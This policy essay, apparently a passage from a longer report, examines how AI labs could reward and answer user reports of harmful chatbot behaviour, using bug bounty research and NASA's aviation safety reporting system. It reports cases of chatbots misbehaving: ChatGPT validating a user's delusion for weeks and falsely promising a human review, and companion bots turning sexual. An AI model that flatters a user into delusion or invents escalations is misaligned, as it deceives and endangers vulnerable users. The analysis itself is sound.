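The people in these surveys were already hunting bugs, most were young men, and they answered in about 2019 and 2020. Their answers are a fair guide to what professional testers want, but a poor guide to what users want in cases like that of the nurse who wants the lab to correct a demeaning remark about Roma parents, or the sister who wants a chatbot to stop encouraging her brother's delusion. Even among the bug hunters, eight interviewees considered other motives more important than money.

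### What higher rewards bought at Google

In July 2024 Google raised the top reward in its main bug bounty from $31,337 to $101,010. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* compares the vulnerabilities people reported in the 18 months before the change with those in the six months after it. The number reported each month rose by 37%. Vulnerabilities from reports that reviewers marked as exceptionally good rose from 1.5 a month to 4.7, and the average payment for them rose from about $5,100 to $13,000. Two Google programmes that kept their old rewards had no significant change. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only about 28 of the best reports in the six months after the change.

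The higher rewards attracted a few very productive newcomers, but not more newcomers overall, and existing hunters moved to more valuable targets. The researchers' explanation is that some reporters are professionals who depend on the income, and others are "incidental" reporters who come across a fault while using a product. Once the payment makes up for the effort of writing a report, paying incidental reporters more has little effect.

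If that also applies to AI, a lab could get better work from professional testers by paying them more, but few additional nurses would send reports. A quicker form would probably encourage more of them to report.

### Reputation

Bounty platforms also reward good reports with points. According to Zheng and colleagues, a reporter on HackerOne gains seven points when the company resolves the fault and none when it finds the report merely informative. The reporter loses five points for a report that doesn't apply and ten for spam.

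If a hunter expects a report to end up as either resolved or not applicable, sending it will raise their score on average only if the chance that it will be resolved is above 5 ÷ 12, or about 42%. That discourages guesses, which helps a security team that gets too many of them. It would be a bad rule for behavioural harm reports, because a lab looking for patterns needs people to report things they are unsure about. If a lab keeps scores at all, it should deduct points for faked evidence but not for an honest report that it couldn't reproduce.

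Reviewers also seem to favour reporters with good reputations. Of the 259 pairs of similar reports Zheng and colleagues examined, the reporter with the higher reputation got the better decision in 155 and the worse one in 66. The two had equal reputations in the other 38. In one pair, both hunters had found that a website lacked protection against clickjacking, a trick that makes people click on something they can't see. The hunter with 8,342 points got a fix and a reward, while the one with 44 was told that the problem had little effect. Bias may not account for the whole difference, since the two reports went to different organisations and experienced hunters may explain a fault's importance better. Still, nine of the hunters Akgul and colleagues interviewed said companies don't take people with little reputation seriously.

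### Aviation's alternative to payment

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its way to Dulles Airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

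In response, the United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in April 1976. The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), can fine pilots and suspend their licences. According to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, the FAA recognised that this would make pilots reluctant to trust it with their mistakes. It therefore asked the space agency NASA to receive the reports instead. NASA doesn't let the system's analysts hold continuing jobs with the FAA or an airline.

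The sender's name is on a strip attached to the form. NASA can use the name to contact the sender with questions. It then stamps the strip and returns it as a receipt without keeping a copy, and removes anything else that could identify the people involved.

Pilots get limited immunity for reporting, not money. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains that the agency can still find that a pilot broke a rule, but will not impose a fine or suspension if:

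- the violation was inadvertent
- it involved no crime or accident and didn't reveal a lack of competence
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years
- the pilot can prove that they sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they should have known about it.

The stamped strip provides the proof. If a report describes a crime or an accident, NASA passes it to the authorities with the reporter's name still attached. The law firm Shackelford also describes a pilot who reported on time but was still suspended for 240 days, because he had knowingly taken a risk that made the violation foreseeable.

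The immunity seems to attract reports, since AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, says pilots often file to get it. The system received about 400 reports a month at first and 106,087 in 2023, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. It now usually receives more than 10,000 a month. Immunity can't explain all of this growth, because people can now file online and organisations can forward reports from their own systems.

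A lab could promise not to ban users who break its policies by accident if they report it within 10 days. Suppose a novelist is writing a murder scene and the chatbot unexpectedly gives a working recipe for a poison. Without the promise, the novelist might close the window and say nothing for fear of losing the account. The deadline would also bring the report in before the lab deleted its records.

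Professional testers break the rules on purpose, so they would fail the first condition. They need permission in advance, which safe harbour provides. Unlike the FAA, a lab both receives the reports and punishes users. People who don't trust it to keep those jobs separate might prefer to report through an outside body that removes their names before passing the reports on.

### Duplicates and credit

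Bug bounties normally pay only the first person to report a fault. *Observations From an Online Security Competition and Its Implications on Crowdsourced Security* (2022) puts duplicates at 30–40% of submissions and notes that people can spend weeks on a fault and get nothing. The rule makes sense because paying for duplicates would encourage people to pass one finding around their friends.

However, the rule rewards speed over quality. *Proposal of a Novel Bug Bounty Implementation Using Gamification* (2020) points out that a second report can contain more useful detail than the first and still count as a duplicate. People who track ordinary software bugs, by contrast, encourage repeat reports.

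First-finder credit fits model behaviour even less well. In the earlier example, a lab needed about 19 reports from Romanian speakers before it could be confident that they were reporting a failure unusually often. The first report might have been a fluke, and the nineteenth triggered the alarm only because 18 others had arrived before it. No single sender discovered the pattern, so it makes more sense to credit all of them.

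Bug bounty hunters' experience suggests that credit helps even without payment. Four of those interviewed by Akgul and colleagues said that being added to the original report makes them more confident that the company isn't lying when it calls their report a duplicate. A lab could similarly link each new complaint to a shared case and tell the sender it has done so, without revealing anyone else's conversation.

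Other schemes are possible:

| Scheme | What it encourages | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Shared credit for everyone who reported a fault | Reports of problems that others may have noticed | People claim to have seen a fault they only read about |
| Payment only after the lab reproduces the fault | Careful evidence | Real faults that are hard to reproduce earn nothing |
| A small fixed award for a useful transcript | Complete conversations | Staged failures and other people's private chats |
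| Thanks by name in a system card | Work by professional testers | Publicity for people who wanted privacy |

The safest way to pay reporters is to pay them only after the lab has reproduced the fault. This gives people no reason to invent faults, a problem that led the curl project to stop paying. But the lab would have to say how many times it had tried to reproduce each fault, because it saves money whenever it fails.

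Awards for transcripts would be a bad idea in cases like the sister's. They would tempt relatives to copy private conversations without permission, and others to fake a breakdown or even encourage a real one.

A system card is a lab's description of a new model and its tests. Thanking the tester there would take almost no effort and could help them find work. The lab could acknowledge the nurse's report by thanking "Romanian-speaking users" without naming anyone.

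Testers can also earn credit by publishing their own findings, if the lab lets them. Nine of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues compared provide for public disclosure, but OpenAI's web form for reporting content doesn't.

### One fault, two ways to pay

Suppose a lab has $2,000 to spend on the fault the nurse found. The model makes a demeaning remark in 1.2% of conversations where users ask her question. Forty users each send one transcript from ordinary use, and the nurse's arrives first. A tester then asks the question 3,000 times and measures the rate. A day later, a second tester shows that the previous version of the model rarely made such remarks.

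Under the first scheme, the lab pays the whole reward to the first person who gives it a reliable way to reproduce the fault. Under the second, the lab pays only after it has reproduced the fault. Each user gets $20, and the testers share the remaining $1,200 according to what each contributed.

| Person | First reliable report | Shared payment |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | $0 | $20 |
| 39 other users | $0 | $780 in total |
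| First tester | $2,000 | $800 |
| Second tester | $0 | $400 |

Under the first scheme, testers will race to find faults they can demonstrate quickly and report them first. Once someone has won, nobody has a financial reason to compare model versions, although that comparison would help engineers most. Ordinary users learn that their reports earn nothing.

The shared scheme gives the second tester a reason to continue, but it also gives people a reason to manufacture transcripts. If the model makes a demeaning remark in 1.2% of attempts, a script would get one about every 83 attempts. At one cent per attempt, a transcript that earns $20 would cost about 83 cents to produce. The lab could limit this by paying each person only once, accepting only conversations from before it announced the award, and checking whether an account had asked the same question dozens of times.

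An advertised award could also create a false pattern, like the television programme in the earlier example, because $20 is worth more to some users than to others and could make one group more willing to report. The lab could avoid this at first by paying people unexpectedly after it had counted the reports, but users would soon hear about the awards and expect them. It seems better to pay testers for evidence and give ordinary users a good reply.

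### What silence costs

Slow or missing responses were the worst problem for the bug hunters whom Akgul and colleagues surveyed. Five of those interviewed mentioned the wait for payment, while others mentioned the wait for a first response, a severity decision or a fix. Four would accept a late payment if the company kept them informed.

Companies also lose information when they communicate badly. Two hunters said they might not report a possible fault if they expected an argument about whether it was in scope. Another said exploiting faults became more attractive when companies were frustrating to deal with.

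Ordinary users have even less reason to persist. *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* reports on interviews held in November 2025 with 20 regular users of AI companions. One participant had been using a companion on the app Nomi.AI to work through emotions when it developed a sexual fetish. The participant asked support for help and tried advice from Reddit, but couldn't stop the behaviour and deleted the companion after two or three weeks. The participant also said that the lead developer told people with similar complaints on the company's forums that they must have prompted the behaviour themselves, and that the developer deleted critical posts.

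Another participant complained to Replika and got a "wall of legalese" from a moderator who suggested the user had probably tried a jailbreak. A third had filed a disability complaint against OpenAI and heard nothing for more than a month. A fourth left Nomi.AI because its developers became confrontational with people who raised problems.

The researchers didn't check these accounts with the companies, and only a few of the 20 participants described trying to report harm. The developers may have been right to blame the user in some cases, since an earlier message or a saved preference can affect what a companion says later. But a company can find out by reading the conversation, with the user's permission. If it blames the user without looking, it loses evidence about the problem and sometimes loses the customer too.

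Allan Brooks, who got only generic replies from OpenAI's support team, had much stronger evidence. His conversation with ChatGPT lasted about 300 hours and ran to more than a million words. For around three weeks, he believed that the fate of the world depended on his supposed mathematical discovery. He had no history of mental illness. Another chatbot, Google's Gemini, helped him see what had happened. He then tried to report ChatGPT's behaviour so that OpenAI could fix it for other users, according to an analysis by Steven Adler that Futurism quotes.

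Nolan (2025) reports in *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* that ChatGPT's false promise of a human review was so convincing that even Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, asked the company whether the chatbot could now alert staff.

Brooks's messages to the support team included excerpts from the conversation, but the staff didn't pass the case to the Trust and Safety team. Adler says that OpenAI already had software that could detect that ChatGPT was validating Brooks too much, but hadn't connected it to the rest of its safety work. Anyone who had combined Brooks's emails with the software's results would have had a well-documented case. OpenAI told Nolan that the conversation involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress.

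Brooks sued OpenAI in November 2025 (Michigan Public, 2026). A prompt reply might not have prevented the lawsuit, but it could have given the company his evidence months earlier. Other people took their experiences to volunteers. The founder of the Human Line Project, a support group, said in 2025 that it was hearing of almost one new case a day, according to Futurism's *Crazy Train*. Because the group's questionnaire didn't ask for transcripts or model versions, much of the information a lab would need from these people never reached anyone.

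### What to put in a reply

Users need a way to tell a real acknowledgement from one a chatbot has made up. The lab could email a receipt with a number the user can check on the lab's website, and train the chatbot to tell users that it can't forward complaints. As in aviation, the receipt would also prove when the user reported the problem.

A later message should explain what the lab found and did. The nurse's might read:

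> Thank you for reporting the remark about Roma parents. We asked the model your question 3,000 times, and it made a similar remark 36 times. We have changed the model, and it made no such remarks in another 3,000 tries. Thirty-nine other people reported the same problem. Please write to us if you see it again.

This message takes some care to write, but the lab can send nearly the same one to all 40 people. If writing it takes half an hour, that is less than a minute per person. The reporters also learn from it that reporting was worthwhile and that the fault could return.

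The lab has to reply differently to the sister, because it can't tell her what is in her brother's account. It can still tell her that a person has read her message, when to expect a decision, and what to do if he gets worse. If the lab says nothing to protect his privacy, she can't tell whether it is ignoring her.

When a report leads to no change, the lab should tell the sender and explain why. The explanation lets the sender correct any misunderstanding, and eight of the bug hunters interviewed said that companies sometimes misread their reports. It won't satisfy everyone, since bug hunters found disappointing decisions nearly as big a problem as no response.

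### What a lab could publish

Individual replies don't show the public whether a reporting system works. NASA's monthly newsletter prints a short table of reports received and alerts issued. In February 2026 its aviation reporting system received 8,846 reports, including 4,695 from airline and air taxi pilots. It issued 36 safety alerts, about one for every 246 reports, and 13 of the alerts were about airports. NASA also prints extracts from reports with the names removed, so pilots can learn from each other's mistakes and see that somebody reads what they send.

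A lab could publish similar figures every three months, but each of them could mislead without some context:

| Figure | How it could mislead | What to publish with it |
|---|---|---|
| Reports received | It rises when more people trust the system | Total use, and reports by channel and language |
| Confirmed rate | It rises if the lab narrows its scope | Real problems outside the scope, and reports the lab couldn't reproduce |
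| Median response time | Automatic replies can make it very short | Time until a person decides, including the slowest tenth of urgent cases |
| Fixes | Some may not work | How often the behaviour occurred before and after |

Suppose software closes 9,900 reports within a minute and staff take three weeks to answer the other 100. The median response time is then under a minute, although everyone with a real problem waited three weeks.

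Aviation authorities have treated a rise in reports as a good sign. FOCA, the Swiss aviation regulator, handled 14,972 reports in 2025 and attributes the increase since 2019 mainly to a better reporting culture. When reports to NASA rose in 2023, the agency called this a sign of a "healthy safety culture", as quoted in AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect 'Healthy Safety Culture'*. A fall can be harder to interpret. ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) describes a drop from 210 reports in January to 146 in June at a group of aviation companies. It suggests that operations may have become safer or that fewer people may have taken part.

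A lab's lawyers would probably object that the figures could help people sue. If the lab announced that it had confirmed 400 reports of a chatbot encouraging delusions, a plaintiff could use the announcement to show that the lab knew about the danger. Journalists would also use the figures. When OpenAI published the share of its weekly users who showed signs of psychosis or mania, Platformer calculated that this came to 560,000 people.

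These risks are real, but keeping the figures private offers limited protection, because a court can order the lab to hand over its records. OpenAI also published its estimates despite the likely headlines. The lab is in a stronger position if it can show what it did about the 400 reports than if it did nothing, which gives the public a good reason to want the figures.

Labs might ask for legal protection like that in aviation, where the FAA can't use most reports to punish the people who sent them. The comparison isn't very close, because a pilot is protected for admitting a mistake, whereas a lab would be protected when other people complained about its product. A pilot's protection also doesn't cover accidents, so a lab could hardly expect its own to cover cases in which someone had already been hurt.

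Privacy is easier to protect in statistics than in transcripts. A count of one suicide in a small country in a particular month could identify a family, but the lab could combine countries, report by quarter and replace very small numbers with "fewer than ten". It should be much more cautious about publishing extracts from transcripts. NASA publishes extracts from pilots' reports, but each report describes one flight, while months of conversation may contain so many personal details that removing the user's name wouldn't hide their identity.

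A lab could also manipulate the figures by making its form hard to find. It would then receive fewer complaints and look safer than a competitor that encouraged them. Publishing the number of reports per million conversations wouldn't fix this, because the lab with the worse form would still look safer. An outside auditor could submit test reports, check a random sample of closed cases and publish the results with the lab's own figures.

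Campaigners could try to inflate a lab's published message count by sending thousands of identical complaints. To limit this, the lab could also publish the number of separate problems reported and how many of them it had reproduced. Ten thousand messages about one answer would then count as one problem.
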